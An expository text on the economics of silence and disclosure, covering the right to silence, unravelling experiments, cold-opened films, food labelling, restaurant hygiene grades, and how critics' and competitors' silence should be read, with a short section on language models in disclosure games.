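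In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Seidmann and Stein (2000) agree that innocent suspects nearly always speak, but argue that the right to silence still protects them. If courts treat silence as a sign of guilt, guilty suspects who would have kept quiet will tell false stories instead. Jurors who understand this will put less trust in every story they cannot check, including the true ones.

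### What false stories do to true ones

Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 suspects are guilty. The innocent suspects all tell true stories that nobody can confirm, and the police expose 40% of false stories. If silence counts as guilt, all 500 guilty suspects lie. The police expose 200 of them, so 300 of the 800 unexposed stories, or 37.5%, come from guilty suspects. If half of the guilty suspects stay silent instead, only 250 lie and the police expose 100 of them. Guilty suspects then tell 150 of the 650 unexposed stories, or 23%.

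Innocent suspects therefore benefit when guilty ones have an alternative to lying. Bentham inferred that the innocent would lose nothing without the right to silence because they do not use it. Seidmann and Stein compare the innocent to a nonsmoker who enjoys the smell of other people's cigarettes and would be sorry to see smoking banned.

An innocent suspect cannot withdraw from an investigation the way the owner of a good car in Lewis's market can decide not to sell. The suspect avoids being distrusted only if she has a solid alibi, which works like a verifiable inspection report.

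Guilty suspects have a reason to choose silence if courts ignore it, because they rarely know what evidence the police hold and a prosecutor can use an exposed lie against them. In the example, if an unexposed story always led to an acquittal, a guilty suspect who lied would go free 60% of the time. He would do better to stay silent only if that gave him a higher chance of going free.

Seidmann and Stein point out that deterring lies through punishment would require a harsher penalty than the one for the original crime, since a liar has a good chance of never being caught. Prosecutors can also offer shorter sentences for confessions, but this weakens deterrence. Seidmann and Stein consider protected silence a way to keep false stories out of court with fewer drawbacks.

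The police can still treat silence as a clue and focus their search on silent suspects. If half of the guilty in the example stay silent, the police can identify 350 of them, the 250 who say nothing and the 100 whose lies the police expose. If all of the guilty lie, the police can identify only 200. Like the relief office's policy, the court's promise to ignore silence is a commitment that brings out information the court has agreed not to act on.

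### When the loss of trust changes a verdict

A 37.5% chance of guilt is far too low for a conviction, so a jury would acquit everyone with an unexposed story in either version of the example. The loss of trust matters only if the other evidence is fairly strong. But if it is too strong, juries will convict silent suspects too, and guilty suspects will gain nothing from silence.

Seidmann and Stein's formal model shows what happens in between. In a version of their numerical example, a witness to a robbery has met the suspect once, either at the robbery, in a shop, on a bus or in a park. The police ask the suspect where they met before he knows what the witness will say. The witness never rules out the true place, but he cannot always tell the robbery from one of the others. He confuses it with the shop 5/12 of the time, and with the bus and the park 7/24 of the time each. A guilty suspect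 who lies must guess which place the witness will confuse with the robbery. The jury convicts if the chance of guilt is above 90%, which is the right standard if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

Suppose the other evidence gives each of 3,200 suspects a 75% chance of being guilty. Then 2,400 are guilty and 800 are innocent. Of the innocent suspects, 200 met the witness in the shop, 300 on the bus and 300 in the park.

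If the jury treats silence as guilt, every guilty suspect lies. If they all said they were in the shop, the jury would convict everyone with that story whom the witness did not clear. In equilibrium, therefore, 1,800 of them claim the shop and 300 claim each of the other places. The witness fails to contradict 750 of the false shop stories and fails to clear about 83 of the suspects who really were in the shop. An uncleared suspect with a shop story is therefore guilty with a probability of exactly 90%, which leaves the jury indifferent between convicting and acquitting. It convicts 30% of these suspects, including 25 innocent ones, and acquits 700 guilty suspects across all the stories.

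If the jury must ignore silence, every guilty suspect stays silent. The jury then decides based on the witness's report and the other evidence. It convicts a silent suspect if the witness says "the shop or the robbery", but acquits him if the witness confuses the robbery with the bus or the park. That frees 1,400 guilty suspects. Only innocent suspects tell stories, so the jury believes and acquits everyone who tells one.

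The right to silence has this effect only for a narrow range of evidence:

| Chance of guilt from the other evidence | Effect of the right to silence |
|---|---|
| Below 69% | It helps only guilty suspects, as Bentham claimed. |
| 69% to 77% | It helps guilty suspects and protects innocent ones who were in the shop. |
| Above 77% | It makes no difference, because silence would not save a guilty suspect. |

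In the example, the right prevents 25 wrongful convictions but also adds 700 wrongful acquittals, or 28 for each innocent suspect it saves. That is more than the nine the jury would accept to avoid one wrongful conviction. Seidmann and Stein concede that the right does more harm than good in this model.

When the model lets crimes differ in severity, a right to silence can benefit society overall. With the right, people who have committed serious crimes stay silent, those who have committed minor ones confess, and juries believe the innocent. Without it, serious offenders would confess to minor crimes if juries believed such confessions. Juries would therefore distrust those confessions, and both kinds of offender would claim to be innocent.

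### Objections to the model

In the model, innocent suspects cannot always prove their stories, but nobody ever contradicts them. In reality, witnesses make mistakes and suspects misremember where they were. If the police in the first example also mistook 10% of true stories for lies, 50 of the 250 apparent liars would be innocent. Speaking would then be risky for innocent suspects too, and some might prefer to say nothing.

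Seidmann and Stein leave out innocent people who stay silent, such as those who fear that a jury would not believe an unusual story. Defendants with criminal records have another reason not to testify, because prosecutors may use their past convictions to discredit them. Leshem, a legal scholar, instead argues that the right to silence gives suspects a safer alternative to speech and makes wrongful conviction less likely for those who would stay silent even without it.

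Bibas, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, points out that by Seidmann and Stein's own account only about 10% to 21% of suspects invoke the right to silence. If those suspects are all guilty and would otherwise lie, their silence reduces the guilty share of unexposed stories in the first example from 37.5% to between 26% and 33%. Seidmann and Stein reply that silence is usually a guilty suspect's best choice, but that many guilty suspects underestimate the risk of being caught in a lie. That may well be true, but it weakens their model, which assumes that suspects choose rationally.

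Guilty suspects also won't use the right if they expect jurors to hold silence against them whatever the judge says. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) finds that guilty defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the jury will respect the right. Otherwise they claim innocence. In a model by the economist Lang, respect for the right has no effect on rightful or wrongful convictions. These different results suggest that theory alone cannot settle the question.

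### What happened in England and Wales

A change in English law allowed researchers to test some of the model's predictions. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 let courts draw inferences when a defendant relied at trial on a fact he had not mentioned to the police, or when he did not testify. According to the magazine The Justice Gap, the police and some senior judges had argued that suspects should give up some of their right to silence in exchange for legal advice.

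Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, shows that the right can reduce wrongful convictions, and may reduce convictions overall, without affecting how many suspects confess. Opponents of the right usually assume that silent suspects would otherwise confess. If Seidmann is correct, penalising silence should increase denials but not confessions.

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned research before and after the change. Bucke, Street and Brown, in *Right of Silence*, evaluated the Act's effects. Seidmann and Stein compare their figures with those from an earlier study of the same police stations:

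| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the study | 1,785 | 1,227 |
| Answered no questions | 10% | 6% |
| Refused some questions | 13% | 10% |

Suspects talked more, but the confession rate did not change significantly, and some officers complained of an increase in "the flannel factor". The fall in silence was concentrated among suspects with lawyers. Before the Act, lawyers had typically advised silence, and afterwards they tended to recommend giving an account.

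These results are evidence against the idea that suspects who stayed silent would mostly have confessed otherwise. They do not show that the new stories were false, because innocent suspects who stopped following advice to stay silent would have changed the figures in the same way. Comparing two periods also cannot rule out other causes, although silence had been becoming more common in the years before the Act.

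The evidence on convictions is less favourable to Seidmann and Stein, who expected the right to silence to lower the conviction rate. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, *Right to Silence*), the Home Office report concluded that the Act did not appear to have affected conviction rates. But an effect might have been too small to notice. In the robbery example, a guilty suspect who switches from silence to lying raises his chance of conviction from 42% to 71%. If the 7% of suspects who gave up silence in England and Wales had all been in that position, they would have raised the overall conviction rate by only about two percentage points.

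Evidence from other countries is weaker. In Singapore, confessions fell and denials rose after the government curtailed the right to silence. In the United States, police cleared fewer serious crimes after the Supreme Court's 1966 *Miranda* ruling, which requires officers to tell suspects that they may remain silent. But police can clear a crime without a conviction. Estimates of how far *Miranda* reduced confessions range from at most 4% to 16%, and Seidmann and Stein think the data are too poor to support either figure.

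### Criminal and civil trials

American law treats silence differently in criminal and civil cases. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court barred prosecutors and judges from telling a jury that a defendant's failure to testify is evidence of guilt. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), a case about a prison disciplinary hearing, it held that the Constitution allows silence to be counted against a party to a civil case who refuses to testify in response to probative evidence.

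*Griffin* rests on the idea that adverse comment penalises defendants for using a constitutional right. *The Fifth Amendment and the Inference of Guilt from Silence* objects that the Court never examined how heavy this penalty was. Seidmann and Stein defend the ruling because it discourages guilty defendants from lying in court, though they admit that their argument is weaker at trial than in police interviews. By the time a defendant decides whether to testify, he has heard the prosecution's main evidence and can fit a story around it. But he may still do badly under cross-examination, and prosecutors may have further evidence to rebut him.

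False testimony in civil cases also makes true testimony less believable. Seidmann and Stein nevertheless accept *Baxter*, because wrongly taking a dollar from a defendant is no worse than wrongly denying one to a plaintiff. They expect inferring fault from silence to prevent more mistakes than it causes, since silence when accused is usually a reliable sign of fault. As a safeguard, federal courts refuse to base liability on silence alone.

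### How often lies are caught

Penalising silence works well when the silent party could not have lied instead, as with drivers who refuse a breath test. A drunk driver cannot give a false sample, so a sober driver's result stays credible even if drunk drivers also have to take the test. The Supreme Court has held that the constitutional privilege does not protect drivers who refuse. Seidmann and Stein think the privilege should protect suspects who refuse to provide a handwriting sample, since a guilty person can disguise his writing, but the Court has ruled otherwise.

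Most statements fall somewhere between a breath test and a story that nobody can check. If half of suspects are guilty, silence counts as guilt and every guilty suspect therefore lies, the value of an unexposed story depends on how many lies the police catch:

| False stories exposed | Unexposed stories that come from guilty suspects |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 40% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% |
| All | None |

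Penalising silence brings out the truth only to the extent that someone catches false statements. If the police expose every lie, a false story is as useless as a forged report that any buyer can detect, and unravelling works. If they expose none, everyone tells a story to avoid the penalty, and jurors learn nothing.

The same limit applies to people whose job is to find fault. If a car buyer pays a mechanic only when he reports a defect, the mechanic has a reason to invent one, so the buyer needs some way to check his reports. AI critics also sometimes invent defects.

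## How people read silence in experiments and markets

Unravelling requires listeners to distrust silence and speakers to expect that distrust. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested both conditions in a laboratory game that removed most other reasons for silence. Disclosure was free, every speaker knew the truth, nobody could lie, and the listeners knew all of this.

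### A guessing game with five numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin describe the game in detail in the working-paper version (2015, revised 2018). The 324 players, mostly undergraduates, took part at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired them anonymously and showed the speaker in each pair a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The speaker could report the number or skip. If she skipped, the message area on the listener's screen stayed blank. The listener then guessed the number, in steps of a half.

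If b is the secret number and a is the guess, the payoffs in points were:

Listener: 110 − 20 × |b − a|^1.4

Speaker: 110 − 20 × (5 − a)^1.4

A listener earned 110 points for an exact guess and 90 for one that was off by 1. Whatever her own number was, a speaker earned 110 if the listener guessed 5, 57 if he guessed 3 and 17 if he guessed 2, and she lost 29 if he guessed 1. If unravelling is complete, every speaker with a 2 or higher reports it, and listeners guess 1 when they see a blank.

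In some sessions players kept the same role throughout, and in others the computer reassigned roles every round. After each round, one group also saw the true number, whether the speaker had reported it, the guess and their own payoff.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers with a 1 who reported it | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Speakers with a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
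| Speakers with a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Speakers with a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Speakers with a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling began as the theory predicts but stopped early. Nearly all speakers with a 4 or 5 reported their number, but most of those with a 2 did not, at least without feedback. When speakers left the report blank, listeners guessed below the average of 3, but their guesses were still too high.

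Silence was still informative. In the fixed-role sessions, 49% of silent speakers had a 1, the worst number, 35% had a 2 and 16% had something higher. Silence therefore raised the chance of a 1 from about 20% to about 50%. The best guess for these speakers was 1.5. Always guessing 1, the equilibrium answer, would have earned a listener about 4 points fewer per silent speaker than the best guess. Always guessing 3 would have earned about 20 fewer.

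Jin and colleagues calculate that a speaker whose number was 2 earned more on average by hiding it. The advantage must have been small, because without feedback the average guess was only 0.04 higher after a blank than after a reported 2.

Some of the overestimate has causes other than misreading silence. Listeners who saw a reported 1 knew the answer, yet their average guess was between 1.25 and 1.53. Jin and colleagues suspect that some of these listeners were rewarding honesty at their own expense. Careless guesses also push the average up, since nobody can guess below 1. But listeners' answers to later questions showed that they also misjudged who was silent, and neither rewarding honesty nor carelessness explains that mistake.

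### How trusting buyers move the threshold

The game has the same five types as the car market in which each grade adds $1,000 of value, so we can use that market to work out how much trust it takes to stop the unravelling. Suppose each owner meets one buyer at random. A share s of buyers infer nothing from silence and pay $3,000 for a car without a report. The others know which owners stay silent and pay the average value of those owners' cars.

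If only owners of grade 1 cars are silent, an owner who says nothing can expect

3,000s + 1,000(1 − s) = 1,000 + 2,000s

This is more than $2,000, the value of a grade 2 car, if s is above 1/2. If owners of grade 2 cars also stay silent, the informed buyers pay $1,500, and a silent owner can expect $1,500 + $1,500s, which is at least $2,000 if s is 1/3 or more.

| Share of trusting buyers | Grades that stay silent |
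|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Either 1 alone, or 1 and 2 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 and 2 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what people expect, because informed buyers think better of a silent owner's car when more grade 2 owners keep quiet. Owners of grade 3 cars show their reports unless every buyer is trusting.

A small share of trusting buyers changes nothing here only because the gaps between grades are large. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold t satisfies

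t = s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × t/2, so t = s / (1 + s)

When 10% of buyers are trusting, speakers whose type is below 0.09 stay silent. The cutoff rises to 1/3 when half of buyers are trusting. Any share of trusting buyers above zero stops the unravelling before it reaches the worst type.

Other buyers' suspicion partly protects trusting buyers. When trusting buyers are rare, only one car in five comes without a report. They pay $3,000 for such a car, which is worth $1,000, so their average loss across all cars is $400. When they are in the majority, two cars in five come without a report and they overpay by $1,500 for each, which raises the average loss to $600.

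### Why listeners trust silence too much

One explanation, limited depth of reasoning, is that listeners stop partway through the unravelling argument, at a guess of 3, 2 or 1.5, instead of following it down to 1.

Another explanation is that people neglect the link between the speaker's type and her silence. The economists Eyster and Rabin built this idea into a theory they called cursed equilibrium, in which a listener knows how often speakers are silent but underrates how much their silence depends on what they know. Her guess is then a mixture of the average for all speakers and the average for silent ones. In the fixed-role sessions, the listeners' average guess fits a weight of 40% on the first:

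0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.73 = 2.24

The average guess alone cannot separate these accounts, since a mixture of people who stop at 3, 2 and 1.5 could produce the same figure. Jin and colleagues got better evidence by asking the players, after the 45 rounds, how often speakers had reported each number. Listeners knew that hardly anyone reported a 1. But in the fixed-role sessions they thought that only 27% of speakers had reported a 2, when 42% had, and they underestimated the rate for 3s as well. They had noticed the link between type and silence but underestimated its strength. The players weren't paid for these answers, so the answers may be rough, but they closely tracked the same people's paid guesses.

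Speakers judged their opponents more accurately than listeners did. Speakers in fixed roles thought that listeners guessed 2.27 on average after a blank, and the actual average was 2.24. So the other half of the premise also fails, because speakers correctly did not expect scepticism.

Many players who seemed naive as listeners seemed sophisticated as speakers, which is hard to explain with a theory that gives each person a fixed depth of reasoning. Jin and colleagues suggest that the listener's task is harder, because a listener has to imagine what a speaker would have done with each of five numbers, while a speaker has to predict only one guess.

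Higher stakes did not improve the guesses. When 57 listeners made one more guess for ten times the usual payoff, they fell 9% short of the best expected payoff, about the same as before. Listeners also guessed too high after a blank in sessions with ten numbers instead of five, where the average guess was 3.42 and the true average was 2.62.

A lack of feedback is the third candidate, and here the evidence is strongest:

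| Rounds | Guess and true average, no feedback, fixed roles | Guess and true average, feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.33 and 1.81 | 2.19 and 1.90 |
| 16–30 | 2.21 and 1.78 | 1.90 and 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.18 and 1.59 | 1.50 and 1.46 |

With feedback, the overestimate had almost vanished by the last 15 rounds. In the last five rounds, every speaker with a 3 reported it, and so did two-thirds of those with a 2. Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the unravelling equilibrium, although speakers still hid a third of the 2s. Changing roles without feedback had little effect.

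Listeners may have learned what to guess without learning why. Even in the feedback sessions, they thought that 32% of speakers with a 2 had reported it, when 50% had, the largest error about 2s in any of the sessions. Someone who sees the true number after every blank can notice that it is usually a 1 or a 2 without thinking about the speaker's motives. There is therefore no reason to expect her to be sceptical in a new setting without feedback.

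Telling listeners how often speakers have disclosed each number is easier than showing them the truth after every round, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the 2015 draft, Jin and colleagues reported that listeners guessed better once they had this information. In the 2018 revision, they reported no significant change. Among listeners who got no round-by-round feedback, the average guess when the speaker disclosed nothing was 2.13 just before they saw the disclosure rates and 2.17 just after.

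Other experiments have come closer to full unravelling. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which buyers bid against each other in auctions, and both the prices and the quality of undisclosed items unravelled. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions introduce their own biases, so the contrast does not show that competition makes people better at reading silence.

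### Films that open without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release. Sometimes they don't, which is called cold opening, and moviegoers decide without reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films with wide American releases and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic revenue.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) explain the design in a companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*. They compared films released from 2000 to 2009, allowing for critics' ratings (published after the opening for films that opened cold), fans' ratings, budgets, advertising, genre, stars and the number of cinemas. If moviegoers judged unreviewed films correctly on average, cold opening should have made no difference. Studios might have sensible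 reasons to avoid critics, such as the disclosure costs discussed earlier, but these would not make audiences too optimistic.

Other patterns suggest that audiences expected too much of cold-opened films. Fans rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. The extra revenue was smaller in markets such as Mexico, where films typically opened after American reviews were available.

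A film with an unusually good trailer might attract a crowd and also tempt the studio to open it cold, without advance reviews. Brown and colleagues argue that studios would advertise such a film heavily, but cold-opened films with unusually high marketing budgets earned less than other cold-opened films. They acknowledge that some other omitted factor could still explain the revenue. Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, and they never withheld a very good one, so we cannot tell from the data how audiences would have treated one.

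The gain also comes mostly from the later years. From 2000 to 2005, studios opened 6% of films cold and gained about 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. From 2006 to 2009, they opened 18% cold and gained about 35%. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios gradually learned how little audiences infer from a lack of reviews.

To test for limited depth of reasoning, they fitted a model in which moviegoers take different numbers of steps of reasoning. A moviegoer who takes no steps expects an unreviewed film to be at the 50th percentile of quality, and one who takes a single step expects the 25th. Zero steps fit the later period best, so the typical moviegoer expected an unreviewed film to be at the 50th percentile when the true average was about the 24th.

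For the earlier period, the model's estimate for moviegoers was an average of 1.6 steps, which would mean that they became more naive over time. Brown and colleagues speculate that young people who have yet to learn keep joining the audience. But the standard error of the earlier estimate is about 10 steps, so the apparent decline may be noise. The model also fits the data only slightly better overall than the equilibrium model, in which audiences assume the worst. Its main advantage is that it predicts a gain from cold opening, while the equilibrium model wrongly predicts a loss.

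A simpler explanation, which requires no failure of reasoning, is that many moviegoers don't notice the silence. Brown and colleagues concede that many probably don't know whether critics saw a film early. A blank box on a screen is hard to miss, but someone who reads few reviews may never notice that one is missing. Moviegoers find out how good the film was, but they learn nothing about silence unless they connect their disappointment to the missing reviews.

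### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

A shopper who buys a fatty salad dressing gets even less feedback, because she cannot easily taste how much fat is in it. Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American manufacturers could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the law. When labels were voluntary, all low-fat dressings had one, but most higher-fat dressings did not.

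Unravelling seems to have stopped partway. The fat content of unlabelled dressings still varied widely, and Mathios found that those with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales once the law required disclosure. Shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, or they would have learned nothing new from the labels on the fattest ones.

That does not prove shoppers were naive. Suppose unlabelled dressings contain 10, 14 or 18 grams of fat per serving and are equally common. A shopper who reasons correctly assumes each has 14 grams, the average. When the labels appear, she buys less of the 18-gram dressings and more of the 10-gram ones. A naive shopper who had assumed 10 grams would also buy less of the 18-gram dressings, but she would buy less of the 14-gram ones too, and no more of the 10-gram ones. Sales of the fattest dressings would fall in either case.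 Total sales of the previously unlabelled dressings would be a better test of whether shoppers had been too trusting.

Jin and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure may be necessary for products like this if the aim is complete disclosure. A mandate spares shoppers from interpreting silence, and it may work even if they never read the labels. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff observe in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that mandatory labelling may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose.

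The best-known example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, which introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) report in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that the cards raised inspection scores, made demand respond to hygiene and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Because an inspector produces the grade, a restaurant cannot avoid disclosure by declining to test itself, whereas sellers in Matthews and Postlewaite's model can.

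The effect on health is now in serious doubt. The original analysis compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found a 20% fall in admissions. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) shows that this finding does not hold with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, and illness then fell sharply across the region. Ho and colleagues applied the same test to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect. Since a few outbreaks account for most admissions, the end of one can easily look like the success of a policy in a short comparison.

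In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion. They find a pronounced decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but concede that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The rest of Southern California is the more convincing comparison because it shared the outbreak. The claim that the cards kept people out of hospital therefore remains unproven. The cards may still have helped, because the designs that avoid false positives lack the power to detect even a substantial benefit.

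The dispute concerns hospital admissions and does not affect the other two findings, but higher inspection scores do not always mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports Ho's findings that grading led to grade inflation in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. Even when a disclosure rule makes every restaurant post its grade, diners may learn little if the grades are unreliable.

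Many restaurants withhold their inspection grades when disclosure is voluntary. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grade cards in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with poor grades may have stayed silent because diners didn't assume the worst. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the worse ones. The paper attributes this partly to countersignalling, which Harbaugh and To found in professors' use of their titles. If Bederson and colleagues are right, a diner who assumed every missing grade was bad would misjudge some of the cleanest restaurants in the county.

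### Language models in disclosure games

Researchers seem to have published very little on how language models behave in disclosure games, either as speakers who could hide a poor result or as listeners who must interpret silence. The closest experiments test related skills.

In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families played The Chameleon, a game in which the players who know a secret must identify the one who does not, without giving the secret away. The models could identify the chameleon, but they revealed so much that they won far less often than they would have with even trivial strategies. This is the opposite of the error made by the people who hid their 2s. The comparison is limited, though, because the models' hints were not verifiable evidence and the models were failing to keep a secret rather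 than choosing to reveal a flaw.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received evidence over three rounds, and the beliefs of larger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, correlated moderately with estimates from Bayes' rule. But a fixed script eventually revealed every piece of evidence, so the task did not require the models to infer what the prosecution was leaving out.

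Jin and colleagues' game would be easy to run with a language model in either role, but a model trained on the economics literature might guess 1 after every blank because it recognises the problem. Against the Harvard players, that guess would have been too low about half the time. A better test would pair the model with speakers whose habits it has no information about and see whether its guesses move towards the numbers those speakers hide.

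## When an opponent could have pointed out the flaw

The Harvard players who guessed too high after a blank had nobody to correct them. A car buyer may get help from a rival dealer, who wants her business and so has a reason to tell her what the owner left out. If the dealer says nothing, she has to decide how much his silence should reassure her.

### How much a critic's silence is worth

Let f be the chance of a flaw before anyone speaks, and d the chance that a critic finds an existing flaw and shows it to the buyer. Suppose he cannot fake a flaw, so he never objects to a sound car. His silence then leaves two possibilities. Either the car is flawed and he failed to expose it, which has probability f(1 − d), or the car is sound, which has probability 1 − f. These add up to 1 − fd, so Bayes' rule gives

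P(flaw | critic silent) = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

If 300 of 1,000 cars are flawed, a critic who exposes 90% of the flawed ones leaves 30 among the 730 cars he does not object to. His silence about a car therefore lowers the chance that it is flawed from 30% to 4%. If he exposes only 30% of the flawed cars, his silence lowers that chance to 23%.

It is easy to overestimate d, because a critic will speak only if he inspects the car, recognises the flaw, can prove it and wants to do so. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, d is only 0.41, and his silence lowers the chance of a flaw to 20%.

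A buyer might therefore look for a second critic. Suppose each critic exposes 70% of flaws, so that the silence of one lowers the chance of a flaw to 11.4%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 9% of flaws, and the silence of both lowers the chance to 3.7%. But if they always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 11.4%. The buyer would then be better off with a second critic who exposed only half of all flaws but did so independently of the first, because the silence of both would lower the chance to 6%.

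Most pairs of critics probably fall in between. Suppose a fifth of flaws are invisible to every critic, and each critic independently exposes 87.5% of the rest. Each still exposes 70% of all flaws, but if two critics stay silent, the chance of a flaw is now 8.3%, and the silence of more critics can't bring it below 7.9%. The silence of five fully independent critics would bring it down to 0.1%.

So a buyer who knows how good each critic is still doesn't know how much evidence their joint silence provides. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) draw the same distinction in *Competition in Persuasion*. Two independent tests of equal quality are more informative than one, but a second test adds nothing if it is perfectly correlated with the first. AI critics could have this problem too, if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

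### When opposed interests bring out the truth

These calculations took the critic's behaviour as given. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between people who hold verifiable evidence will reveal all of it. Their answer depends on how well the listener reasons, what she knows, and how far the speakers' interests conflict.

A listener who thinks strategically may not need competing speakers. If she knows what there is to disclose and what the speaker wants, she can treat silence sceptically, and a single speaker will reveal everything.

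Buyers may not need this sophistication if the people who hold the information have opposed interests. In the market with five grades of car, naive buyers pay $3,000 for any car without a report, so owners show only grades 4 and 5, and buyers overpay for grades 1 and 2. Suppose a rival dealer has a copy of every report and gains whenever a buyer thinks less of the owner's car. He will show the reports for grades 1 and 2. Only grade 3 cars are then sold without a report, and $3,000 is the right price for them.

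The buyer learns the car's true grade whatever she guesses at first, and she doesn't have to think about anyone's motives. If she had assumed that every car was a grade 4, the owner would have proved it when the car was a 5, and the rival would have proved it when the car was a 1, 2 or 3. Any mistake she makes hurts either the owner or the rival, and the one it hurts can correct it.

According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state of the world, some speaker wants that state known. That speaker also has to know the truth and be able to prove it. Adding speakers doesn't help a naive buyer if they all want the same thing. The owner's brother may know as much about the car as she does, but he will be silent about the same grades. Even a rival may not want to expose a faulty gearbox if his own cars have the same fault, because the warning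 might reduce his own sales.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also replace sophistication when the listener is trying to do what is best for the speakers. Suppose a head office wants to give a machine to whichever of two divisions would earn more from it. If the office is about to choose the wrong division, the other would gain from getting the machine and so has a reason to prove its case. More generally, any decision that gives the speakers less total welfare than the right one must leave at least one of them worse off. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

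A listener may not need to know which speaker wants what. The minister whose adviser had a secret favourite policy could not tell how to interpret his silence. If she had a second adviser with the opposite favourite and access to the same study, one of them would want to show it to her whatever it found. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that a listener who knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict can reach the right conclusion even if the speakers can prove surprisingly little, because one of them will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

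### Who should lose when both sides are silent

This reasoning fails if it's possible that neither side has evidence. In the market where one owner in five has never had her car inspected, owners with clean reports show them, which leaves 300 flawed and 140 sound cars with no report shown. If a rival dealer then exposes some of the flawed cars, the remaining cars still include both flawed and sound ones.

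| Share of flaws the rival exposes | Flawed cars left | Sound cars left | Chance of a flaw when both are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 140 | 68% |
| 30% | 210 | 140 | 60% |
| 80% | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 90% | 30 | 140 | 18% |

If s is the chance that the owner of a sound car can prove it sound, the odds of a flaw after both sides stay silent are

f / (1 − f) × (1 − d) / (1 − s)

When d and s are equal, as in the third row, the two silences cancel out and the buyer's estimate stays at 30%. Otherwise, silence from both sides counts against the side that was more likely to have had proof.

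Courts face this problem when neither party produces decisive evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a court in an adversary system generally cannot search for evidence itself, so a burden of proof rule assigns the task of presenting it. Another part of the burden determines who loses if the court finds both sides equally convincing. If a court held the owner liable whenever a flaw was more likely than not, she would lose against the rival who exposes 30% of flaws and win against the one who exposes 90%, even though the court saw no evidence in either case.

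*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The parties' evidence is verifiable, but how much they know is not, so the unravelling argument fails. According to the summary in *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), each party may learn whether the right amount is above or below various levels, and in equilibrium the plaintiff reports only evidence that it is high and the defendant only evidence that it is low.

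Shin derives a simple rule for the arbitrator and shows how it should change with the quality of each party's information. The car example suggests which way it should change. A plaintiff usually knows a good deal about her own losses, so if she can prove only that she lost at least $40,000, she probably did not lose much more. Her failure to prove a larger loss would matter less if the defendant held all the records.

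In a preliminary draft of *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) model two opposed advocates who pay to provide information, and find that the best burden of proof favours the one with higher costs. It makes sense to expect more evidence from the side that could have produced it at lower cost.

### When competitors prefer silence

Competition can also reduce the information that reaches a listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of being highly effective for any patient. Each company decides whether to let patients learn how well its drug would work for them. Half of patients always take whichever drug looks better. The other half take a drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. The table gives one company's share of all patients.

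| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals everything | 20% | 34% |

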